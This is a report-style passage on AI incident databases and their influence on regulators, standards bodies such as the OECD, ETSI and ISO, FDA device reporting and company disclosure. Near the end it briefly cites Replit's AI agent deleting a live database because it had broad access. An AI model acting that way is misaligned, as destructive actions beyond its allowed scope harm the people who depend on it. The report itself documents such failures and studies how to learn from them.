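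The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. The list had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, most of them for radiology. It is incomplete because the FDA finds devices largely by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions.

Reports of harm are in a separate database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that their device may have contributed to it. They must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again, so MAUDE includes some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

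Take ContaCT, software from the company Viz.ai that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The FDA's list gives its submission number, DEN170073, and its product code, QAS. Someone who wants to know what has gone wrong with it can proceed in three steps:

1. Search MAUDE for the submission number, which identifies this authorisation.
2. Search for the names of the product and the company, because some reports leave out the number and later versions may have a different one.
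3. Read the narratives, to remove duplicates and check whether the AI was involved.

Product code QAS also covers other companies' software for sorting urgent scans, so a search for the code alone would mix reports about ContaCT with reports about competing products.

This is still much easier than searching news stories for a product's many possible names, but it works only for medical devices. The hospital note-taker from earlier sections would probably appear in neither database, since software that only drafts a doctor's notes isn't usually a medical device.

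### What the device reports reveal about AI

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, chiefly a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Most of the devices had no reports, but that doesn't show they were safe.

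A report on an AI-enabled device may have little to do with AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 such reports in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* and judged that AI might have contributed in 108 cases (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell. Counting all 429 as AI failures could therefore exaggerate the problem by a factor of four, though the 108 might leave out many real ones.

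An earlier study, *More than algorithms* by Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), examined 266 events. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved a mistake in using the device, but those events were about four times as likely to cause harm. So a hospital may need to check its scanners and staff training as well as the algorithm.

Important fields are often blank or wrong. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers more than four million reports on devices of all kinds. Manufacturers had filed about 71% on time and about 14% late. The rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time.

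Even carefully completed MAUDE reports would have a deeper problem, because the database was built for devices that break. Its reports have fields for a serial number, a lot number and whether the maker can examine the device. These suit a cracked pump, but they work less well when software cleared to detect 90% of brain bleeds misses one. The software hasn't broken, because everyone expected it to miss some. The doctor who trusted it may not discover the error, and a colleague who does may blame the doctor.

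If the software gets worse after a hospital buys a new scanner, someone would have to compare hundreds of its results with the final diagnoses to prove it, because one missed bleed would not be enough. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system is poorly suited to such gradual changes. A standard field for the software version and its output would help, but hospitals would also have to monitor accuracy routinely.

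### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

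These figures show that companies find and correct errors in AI devices, including errors of judgement. The evidence that MAUDE prompts recalls is much weaker, because the study didn't trace what led to each one. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and many probably relied on their own tests or on customers' complaints.

MAUDE's value to outsiders has also depended on what the FDA chose to put in it. For years the agency let some manufacturers report known problems in summaries that the public couldn't see. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (Kaiser Health News, 2019) counted at least 1.1 million incidents reported this way since 2016. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old records.

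### What general AI incident databases lack

The Cruise cases suggest that three things made action possible. The law required companies to report crashes and made misleading reports punishable. Each report identified the vehicle and its maker, so investigators could connect ten crashes to one company's software. NHTSA could also demand thousands of internal records and press for a recall.

No law requires anyone to report incidents to AIID, the OECD's monitor or AIAAIC, and the people who run them cannot compel anyone to provide information or act. Their records often name a product, but seldom the exact version. If AIID's editors noticed ten similar failures by one company's AI agent, they could link the records and publicise the pattern, but they could not make the company or a regulator respond. Newer laws do require AI developers to report, but they cover few events and do not give the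 public product-level reports.

General databases have some advantages over the mandatory ones. They can record harms that involve no crash or injury, they aren't limited to a list of companies, and they can draw on news articles, which companies can't redact. NHTSA used public videos and news stories to find cases that its own database had missed.

The comparison also has limits. A crash happens at a known time and place, and an air bag's deployment may trigger an automatic report, but a rejected job applicant gets no such signal that an AI system was at fault. Cruise ran its own small fleet and could update every car, whereas a company that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to fix a fault in that model. NHTSA and the FDA had legal powers, specialist staff and established rules on defects long before AI arrived, so a new reporting law without these would probably achieve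 less.

Nobody has measured how many injuries either database has prevented. The hard-braking case is good evidence that mandatory reports can lead to an investigation and then a repair, but it is only one case. NHTSA might have found the same fault through complaints or videos, though probably later.

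## Have incident databases influenced laws and standards?

In the Cruise case, NHTSA's files link ten crash reports to an investigation and then a recall. No similar documents seem to link the records of a general AI incident database to a law. The databases have more clearly influenced standards, by helping to shape the forms that governments and companies may use to report AI incidents in future.

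### A scale of evidence

"Influence" can mean anything from a footnote to a changed vote, so it helps to separate three levels, from weakest to strongest:

- Citation: an official document, bill or expert report mentions a database or uses its figures. The writer evidently knew about the database, but may already have made up their mind.
- Adoption: a law, standard or official form takes over a database's definitions, categories or fields. This affects what people report later, even if no incident in the database ever persuaded anyone.
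- Decisive use: drafts, minutes or testimony show that policymakers would have decided differently without the data.

Suppose a legislator is drafting a bill on medical software. Mentioning AIID's records of several dosing errors in the accompanying memo would count as citation, and copying AIID's definition of an incident into the bill would count as adoption. It would be decisive use if the first draft left out note-taking software and, according to the memo, staff added it after finding those dosing errors.

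Advice from a database's staff is no stronger evidence of influence than citation, because it gives them a chance to influence a decision but doesn't show that they did. Paeth and colleagues report that they have acted as experts for governments that want to build their own incident databases. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, urged a NIST workshop in May to specify which type of incident it meant. NIST had announced that the workshop would inform its later work.

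### Who cites the databases, and for what

Most of the documented cases of influence are citations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a prominent assessment by a large international group of experts, lists McGregor's founding paper on AIID and the OECD's monitor (AIM) among its references. These experts clearly consider the databases respectable sources, but an entry in a long reference list doesn't show that any of the report's conclusions depend on the databases.

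*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from November 2026, uses the OECD's data more heavily. It charts AIM's incidents and hazards from January 2020 to August 2026 and lists misuse and crime among the most pronounced risks. It supports its claim that this risk is severe partly by noting that incident numbers are still rising rapidly. That is a weak argument, because a count doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

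The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, cited the databases' limits in arguing that the US government had no adequate way to track AI incidents. It pointed out that AIID's operator and the OECD mainly collect incidents the media have already reported. The shortcomings of existing databases can therefore strengthen the case for a new law. H.R. 9333, the House bill on voluntary reporting, would fill part of the gap, but there is no public evidence that the Federation's argument led to the bill.

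The European Commission has made the most significant citation by a regulator. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Commission said in its draft guidance on serious incidents that it intended to align incident monitoring with international standards, including AIM and the OECD's common reporting framework. This goes slightly further than citing them, but the Commission would be adopting them only if its final reporting form used the OECD's fields.

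Citations in bills and official impact assessments are harder to find. The *AI Incident Database* page in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has a form where people can describe how they have used the database, but the page lists no examples. Few users may bother to fill in the form, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that officials don't use the database.

Incident databases may also influence policy through newspapers. AIID's editors wrote early in 2026 that deepfake fraud had become a standard business model, and a Guardian article that February took up their analysis, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). A minister who read the article might have asked officials to look into such fraud without hearing of AIID, and counting citations would not capture that influence.

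### AIID and the OECD framework

AIID's strongest claim to influence concerns standards. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the OECD had built its reporting framework on foundations AIID "helped lay", and that the framework then "kicked off" work on incident standards at the European standards body ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

The OECD's document supports the first half of this claim, though AIID's role was modest. Perset and colleagues drew their list of possible criteria from four sources, and only AIID came from outside the OECD. They thank McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote the study of AIID's hard cases, for their contributions. They also thank Heather Frase, who co-wrote CSET's harm framework and now sits on the board of AIID's operator.

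Perset and colleagues examined AIID's CSET and GMF taxonomies, which have 70 and 18 criteria respectively. But they took five of the framework's eight groups of criteria from an earlier OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. The sources they credit for the answers submitters can choose from are OECD publications, an international list of industries, the US cybersecurity agency and the EU, but not AIID. They also kept the OECD's definition of an incident, which excludes the near misses that AIID includes.

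This is only partial adoption. AIID helped the OECD decide what a report should contain, but the incidents it recorded seem to have mattered much less, since the framework would look the same whether AIID had recorded 500 or 5,000.

### From the OECD to ISO and ETSI

The ISO part of the claim is well documented. Garris explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the OECD presented its framework to the international committee on AI standards in spring 2025 and asked it to turn the framework into a standard. The committee agreed, and work began that July with Garris as project editor.

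The OECD report's link to ETSI's project is a little weaker. ITU's *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI* (2025) shows that ETSI had started the project by August 2025, within months of the report's publication. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) credits the OECD report but also cites new legal duties, especially under the EU's AI Act. "Kicked off" is therefore accurate for ISO, but ETSI had at least one other reason to act.

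| Standard | State | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 158, part 1 | Published March 2026 | A format for directories that help people find incident databases and related resources |
| ETSI TS 104 158, part 2 | Published March 2026 | A format for a single incident report |
| ETSI TS 104 158, part 3 | Named in the first two parts | A format for security incidents |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Working draft; target date October 19, 2027 | A list of data elements for incident reports, currently 36 |

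ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) is the clearest example of adoption in this field. Apart from a version number, its record has 29 fields, which match the OECD's 29 criteria in the same order. The standard also uses the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards.

AIID plays a much smaller role in ETSI's standard. In the first part, ETSI lists AIID, AIM and the MIT AI Risk Repository as background reading that is not required for compliance. It mentions them mainly to show that existing collections are hard to find and can't easily exchange data. It also cites McGregor's founding paper in support of a common framework. ETSI borrowed from a decentralised version of the numbering system for software weaknesses for its directory format, and the same kind of system inspired AIID in 2018.

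By the ISO stage, AIID is hardly mentioned anymore. *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the proposal that the British Standards Institution published for comment, credits a group of more than 60 experts and the approval of 44 countries, but doesn't mention AIID. Garris's list of the frameworks his team has analysed so far includes the FDA's device database, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, but not AIID.

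The ISO draft has nevertheless moved towards AIID on the important question of whether near misses count as incidents. Its definition covers an event that "results or can result in harm", and a note states that this includes near misses. Under the draft, the hospital's wrong dose would be an incident even though the pharmacist caught it. Garris's team adapted the wording from an existing ISO standard, so the resemblance doesn't show that AIID influenced the draft.

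ISO still lists *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* as under development, and the draft has several rounds of review ahead. According to Garris, the finished standard won't cover when someone should report an incident, who should report it, or to whom, which are the most contested questions. Companies will be free to ignore both standards unless a law or contract requires them to use one.

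### Similar wording in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also appears to have taken its definition of a "serious incident" from the OECD. In the versions that Sidhu and colleagues quote, the two definitions list nearly the same harms, although the Act sets a higher threshold for most of them.

But the Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, already covered death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's expert group on incidents didn't begin work until January 2023, and one of its co-chairs came from the Commission. The shared wording is good evidence of a connection, but given these dates, the OECD probably borrowed from the EU at least as much as the EU borrowed from the OECD.

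### How the EU came to ban "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A companion rule bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026) confirms the starting date.

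The ban is a good test of whether incident databases influence legislators, because the databases had plenty of relevant material for them to use. In one count of AIID's records, more than half of the 2025 incidents involved deepfakes.

The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include the ban. Around the end of that year, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The results spread publicly and drew worldwide press coverage, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X. Parliament approved the amendments, with the ban added, in June (the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)).

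Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the amendments through, says in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* that he made sure the package dealt with the issue. He argues from the harm to victims, asking readers to imagine a young woman who finds that someone has turned her photo into a sexual image. He names no database, gives no incident count and mentions no lawsuit.

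There is no public evidence that legislators even cited an incident database when they adopted the ban. Internal papers could show otherwise, since a politician's statement to the press is a poor guide to what his staff read. The Grok scandal most likely prompted the ban, because it came after a proposal without one and before the law that included it. The scandal also gave legislators a harm they could explain in a sentence. Lawsuits seem to have mattered less.

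AIM recorded research on these apps, but only after the EU had adopted the law. On July 14, the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarised a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The institute had found that YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to nudification apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Even an earlier entry might have made little difference, because legislators could have got the same findings from the institute itself.

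The scandal that legislators were reacting to may also have raised AIM's monthly incident count, which peaked in January 2026, when the Grok story was in the news. A rise in incident counts shortly before the EU acted would not show that the counts caused the ban.

### Slow influence or single events?

People who think the databases matter can reply that they set the agenda slowly, by giving officials a vocabulary, examples and a few experts to call. Looking only for decisive uses would miss this influence. Hoefer argues that people can dismiss one strange event as an exception, but a collection reveals patterns. The ISO standard is the best evidence of slow influence. If it appears on schedule, it will come almost five years after the OECD's expert group began work, and few people who use the form will know that AIID had any part in it.

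The weakness of this argument is that invisible influence is very hard to disprove. If citations count as evidence of influence, and missing citations count as evidence of invisible influence, no finding could count against the databases. Supporters should be able to name something that would have been different without the databases. For the OECD framework, they can point to AIID, one of the four sources, but they have nothing comparable for the nudification ban.

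Sceptics think that single prominent events, rather than databases, lead to changes in laws and standards. Besides the Grok scandal, they can point to October 2026, when the White House's demand for incident reports and the federal practices followed within days of Anthropic's disclosures. The company released that information itself, and no database was needed to draw attention to it.

But the agencies are unlikely to have written ten detailed practices in a few days. NIST had been discussing definitions and incident types since at least its May workshop, where McGregor spoke. Anthropic's disclosure probably affected the timing of the practices and the attention they received more than their content. It is unclear whether McGregor's advice affected the content. He wanted the agencies to specify the type of incident, and they did define a "control incident" separately from a cybersecurity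 incident. But they could easily have reached that distinction without him.

The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on why governments act when they do. There is a better case that the databases have influenced what information incident reporting forms collect. This matters less to voters, but it will determine what regulators can learn from future incidents.

No published study appears to have measured how often policymakers use these databases, or what they do with them. Interviews by Mengesha and colleagues show that government staff would find better incident data useful, but not whether they use the existing databases. AIID's user figures don't show how many of its users work for governments. A useful study would interview the people who drafted several recent laws and compare early drafts of those laws with the final texts. As a simpler first step, the OECD could ask the officials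 on its AI working party to name any decision for which they had consulted AIM.

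## Do companies act on recorded incidents?

Companies seldom tell investors about specific AI incidents that involve them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) to 21 US-listed companies. The companies specifically identified only four of these incidents in their securities filings within a year.

A filing is only one sign that a company has noticed an incident. A company can know about an incident without writing about it, change its documents without changing its product, or change the product without reducing harm. There is far more evidence on whether companies know about incidents and change their documents than on whether they change their products or reduce harm.

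### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla began with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. For each one, they checked whether any developer or deployer named in AIID was a US-listed company or had a listed parent. A Waymo incident, for example, counts towards Alphabet. If an incident involved several listed companies, they kept only one of the companies.

The researchers excluded most incidents at this stage. In 400 cases they couldn't identify the organisation with enough confidence, and in 398 the record named no particular firm. Another 243 involved private companies, and 41 involved foreign-listed or delisted ones.

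For the remaining 307, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events for the 12 months after the incident. They looked for mentions of the product or event, the type of technology and the type of harm, then read the passages they found.

| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
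| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

If a company's chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime, and the company's next annual report warned that its AI "may produce inaccurate content", the case would belong in the third row. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm.

The finding that disclosure is rare seems reliable for this sample. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the bottom two rows and found no disclosure they had missed. The division between the top two rows is less reliable, because a second coder disagreed about all three legal cases. One of these cases moved to the top row after a recheck, but the total for the two rows stayed at seven.

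The sample is also narrow, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the 307 incidents. An incident can do terrible harm to a person and still be too small to affect Alphabet's finances. The general test in US securities law is whether a reasonable investor would find the information important, and the law had no general rule on AI incidents during the study period.

A company that doesn't mention an incident in its filings therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law, hidden the incident or failed to fix the product. It may have discussed the incident on its website or in a call with investors, neither of which the researchers searched. In 22 cases, the company had only hosted someone else's content or had no clear role. But someone who reads only the filings will miss nearly all the incidents in AIID.

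Most of the disclosed cases involved financial losses or legal matters. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. Both companies acted, but large losses gave them reason to act whether or not anyone recorded an incident. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific or legal disclosure.

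General warnings about AI risk have meanwhile become common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic or gave no details about the company's efforts to reduce the risk. Neither study shows that recorded incidents led companies to change their documents.

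### Who responds after an AI harms someone

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for responses in AIID itself. In March 2025 they downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports and sorted them by who was harmed and who was responsible. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had a response label.

At the time, AIID defined a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. Editors had labelled 163 reports as responses, but only five fitted the definition. Most of the others described what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. For example, one developer answered criticism of its sepsis-prediction software by pointing out that hospitals could adjust the model themselves.

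Even the five official responses contained little detail. Microsoft published a blog post about learning from the experience after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images and promised to fix the problem. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies said they would improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

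Response labels were less common when it was clearer which company was responsible. A single organisation both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response label. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of the labelled ones.

The second comparison is easy to misread because most incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from people who had neither developed nor deployed the AI. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, AIID collected 21 reports of reactions by parents, the school, police and lawmakers, but whoever made the images had not taken responsibility.

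Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more seriously when an incident harms an organisation than when it harms users. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay but opened an investigation into another incident, which harmed an organisation. They call this evidence tentative, and two incidents that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish a pattern.

The evidence on legal pressure is slightly better but still thin. In seven of the incidents with a response label, a company's own system had harmed its users. Authorities held the company to account in three, including under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly just acknowledged the problem or temporarily switched off a feature.

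All these figures depend on what journalists chose to report and what AIID's editors chose to add. A company that quietly repaired its product would look the same as one that did nothing. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little, perhaps partly because they fear lawsuits.

### The risks developers write down

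Developers could also use past incidents to write better warnings. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing warnings match recorded harms. In July 2024, they collected about 460,000 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where developers publish these documents alongside their models.

Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining sections. They then sorted these mentions and 869 AIID incidents into the same categories.

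| Category | Share of risks that developers mention | Share of AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, which includes fraud and deepfake scams. One developer's card for a video model warned only that the model "outputs realistic faces", which wouldn't help a bank prepare for a video caller using a cloned face.

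AIID's 22% may overstate malicious use, since scams are easier to notice than many other harms. In the developers' column, a few popular texts count many times because many cards copy their risk sections from others. Model cards also describe models, often ones that individuals uploaded, whereas many incidents depend on a finished product and who used it. Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 4% and 22%.

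These documents also show little sign of having improved as AIID grew. The share of model cards with a risk section fell from about 17% in 2022 to about 14% in 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones, and that their developers reused text from the original model cards.

### What news articles say people did

For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents through the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and an MIT collection. They used a language model to extract the actions taken in response, and found at least one in 6,893 articles (71%).

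They tried to fit these actions into an existing MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which its makers had built from 13 published frameworks. The taxonomy had 23 subcategories, such as testing, monitoring and staged release. The researchers had to add nine more, in four new groups:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as limiting a feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
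- avoidance and denial

The new subcategories account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%. So people often respond to incidents quite differently from how the frameworks recommend.

However, the labels are not enough to answer the question in the paper's title. Denying a problem is a response, but it doesn't reduce any risk, and a regulator's fine is not an action by the company. The researchers also counted articles, so one widely covered event can add many labels. Above all, an article from the week of an incident may report that a company promised to fix its product but can't show whether the fix worked. Finding that out would take a later test or, for some products, recall records.

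### Matching a planned use to past incidents

A company that wants to learn from AIID first has to find the relevant records. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains why the obvious method, searching for the vendor's name, fails. If the vendor's model is popular, the search returns incidents from many unrelated uses. It can also miss the most relevant incident, which may involve a different vendor's product.

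Their post describes a method that AIID's sponsor Trustible developed to compare what systems are for. It has four steps:

1. Software writes a short statement of what the system in each past incident was meant to do, as someone might have written it before anything went wrong.
2. It writes a similar statement for the company's planned use, from the company's own inventory of AI systems, and leaves out details such as data handling and review status.
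3. It turns each statement into a vector, the same kind of list of numbers that Russo and colleagues used to match reports to incidents.
4. It ranks the incidents by how similar their vectors are to the planned use.

Without the first two steps, the software would be comparing two different kinds of text, because incident records mostly describe failures while company documents describe purposes.

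In this example, the hospital plans to buy note-taking software from an invented vendor A. Each use is described by a vector of three numbers, which show how much it involves health care, turning speech into text, and customer service. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers with no plain meaning.

| Intended use | Vendor | Vector | Similarity to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: draft notes from recorded consultations | A | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | |
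| Incident 1: transcribe interviews with patients | B | (0.8, 0.9, 0.0) | 0.99 |
| Incident 2: answer patients' questions about symptoms | C | (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.72 |
| Incident 3: answer bank customers' questions about fees | A | (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.16 |

The example uses cosine similarity, a common measure:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first vector × length of the second)

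For incident 1, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 1.44. The two lengths are about 1.208 and 1.204, so the similarity is 1.44 ÷ 1.455, or 0.99.

A search for vendor A would return only the bank's chatbot, but the matching method ranks vendor B's transcription tool first. If that tool had added sentences that nobody spoke, the hospital would know to test vendor A's software for the same error before buying it.

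Two systems with a high score have similar purposes but may not share a fault. The method could also miss dangers that come from how a company sets up a product. "Build software from a user's description" fairly describes the purpose of Replit's agent but leaves out the access that let it delete a live database. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks incidents by technical, operational and user-facing attributes, which might catch more of these differences. Vendor names are still useful when a product has a known defect.

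Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. AIID misses many events, so finding no match doesn't mean a use is safe. The software may also misstate what a system was for.

Kornilova works for Trustible, and her two co-authors run and edit AIID. AIID states that Trustible did not pay for the post. The method is sensible, but the post gives no evidence that customers changed their products or had fewer incidents after using it.

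### What happens when people read about incidents

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari tested the first step, awareness, directly in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023). They used AIID in an 80-minute class for graduate students at an American university. Students explored ten incidents each, picked one to examine, and then worked in teams to find and submit an incident that the database lacked.

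Thirty students filled in questionnaires before and after the class. Two-thirds said using AIID made them more motivated to take the course. As a group, they also became more likely to see safety and accountability as the most urgent values, and less likely to choose fairness, privacy and transparency. The study had no control group, two of the researchers taught the course, and the second questionnaire came within three days. The study is reasonable evidence that the database can keep students interested, but it can't show whether they later built safer products.

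*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows people relevant incident reports while they write instructions for a language model. The tool also uses AI to suggest possible uses, the people affected and the harms. The 42 participants worked at Google, and each listed possible harms from an AI feature before and after trying one of three aids. Those who used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms on average the second time, and those who used a simpler version listed three more. Those who used a standard written guide showed almost no change.

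That is a large effect for a short session, but the incidents may have contributed little to it. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the tool's other features because some incidents seemed irrelevant and the articles took time to read. This is a good reason to improve how the tool matches incidents.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a real decision. The tool it presents writes a risk report about a model using other model cards and 649 AIID incidents. In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company. They then read about a past incident, read a risk report, and could change their choice.

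Each participant chose a model once with the tool's report and once with ordinary model cards. Developers and designers gave better reasons for their choices with the tool's report. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with the tool's report, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants saw an incident in both conditions, so the experiment can't isolate the incident's effect. They also didn't have to face the consequences of their choices.

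The closest evidence of changed practice comes from *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for "responsible AI". Practitioners read either vivid or plainer stories about harm. In a later survey, those who had read the vivid stories described concrete changes to how they collected data and checked its quality, while the others mostly described vague intentions or no change. These changes were self-reported, and the stories were not necessarily records from the AI Incident Database (AIID).

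### Do the same failures happen again?

AIID's founders wanted to stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes. None of these studies measured whether recorded failures became rarer, which would be the most direct test of whether that happened.

Similar failures have recurred at different companies. Feffer and colleagues point out that Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 and that Meta's labelled Black men as primates in 2021. YouTube recommended violent videos to children in 2017, and TikTok recommended dangerous "blackout challenge" videos to young users in 2021. Both 2021 failures came after AIID's launch.

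These cases show that a public record does not guarantee that companies will prevent similar faults. The record may still have had some effect. Nobody knows whether staff at Meta or TikTok had consulted it, or how many other companies found a similar fault and fixed it before release.

Repeats are also hard to count, partly because it is unsettled what counts as one incident, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. If a database groups repeats under one incident number, a product that fails every week may look as if it failed once.

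A fairer test would track companies rather than news. Trustible could send incident alerts to a randomly chosen half of its willing customers for six months before sending them to the rest. Researchers could then compare which products the two groups tested or changed, and how often those products failed per thousand uses, according to the companies' own logs.

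## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account with these databases?

Holding someone to account for an AI failure takes several steps, and most databases help with only one or two of them. Suppose the hospital's note-taking software writes down the wrong dose and, this time, the patient receives it and falls ill. Five things then have to happen:

1. The event becomes known. Someone on the ward has to notice the wrong dose and realise that the software wrote it.
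2. Someone identifies the product and the organisations responsible for it. These could include the hospital, the software company and the developer of the underlying model.
3. An investigator establishes the cause. The software may have misheard the doctor, its maker may have left out a dose check, or the doctor may have signed the note without reading it.
4. Someone has to answer for the failure, usually because a court or regulator can demand an explanation.
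5. A remedy or penalty follows, such as compensation, a fine or a repaired product.

### Where each database stops

| Database | How far it usually gets | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Product catalogues | Identify a product and its maker | They record few events, and many safety fields are blank |
| Government registers | Identify a product and often the public body that uses it | They have no field for incidents |
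| AIM | Makes an event known | It has no label for the developer or deployer |
| AIID and AIAAIC | Make an event known and often name the companies | Public sources seldom show the cause |
| FDA device reports | Identify the product | Many reports are too thin to show whether AI contributed |
| A company's own records | Can show the cause | Outsiders can't see them |
| Confidential reports under EU and California law | Can give a regulator grounds to act | They cover only the gravest events, and the public can't read them |
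| NHTSA crash reports | Can lead to a recall or penalty | They cover only crashes, and only certain companies must report |

Public incident databases usually don't record why a system failed, because the journalists they rely on seldom see its logs. Ezell and colleagues conclude that these databases support accountability only indirectly, by making the public aware of failures. A company has much better evidence. When a user reports a problem to OpenAI, for example, the report can include a conversation number that staff can use to find the logs. But nobody outside the company can check the company's analysis of the problem.

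Public awareness can still help the patient, but only if she knows that software wrote her dose. If AIID already had a record of a similar dosing error, her lawyer could argue that the software company should have foreseen the danger. Hoefer expects incident reports to help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones.

AIID's founders also designed it to help companies learn, which is a different goal from holding them to account. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try to achieve both learning and accountability. People report mistakes more openly if they don't expect a fine, but regulators need penalties to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two goals.

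### Liability as a deterrent

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence, but plaintiffs can use a company's written record of harm against it in court. McGregor mainly blames this risk for the failure of his shared network. A plaintiff seeking damages has to show they were harmed, and in American lawsuits each side can demand relevant documents from the other. An engineer's honest account of what went wrong could therefore become the plaintiff's best evidence.

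McGregor thinks this risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He expects courts to apply product liability law to AI systems too. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records but don't label anything as a harm.

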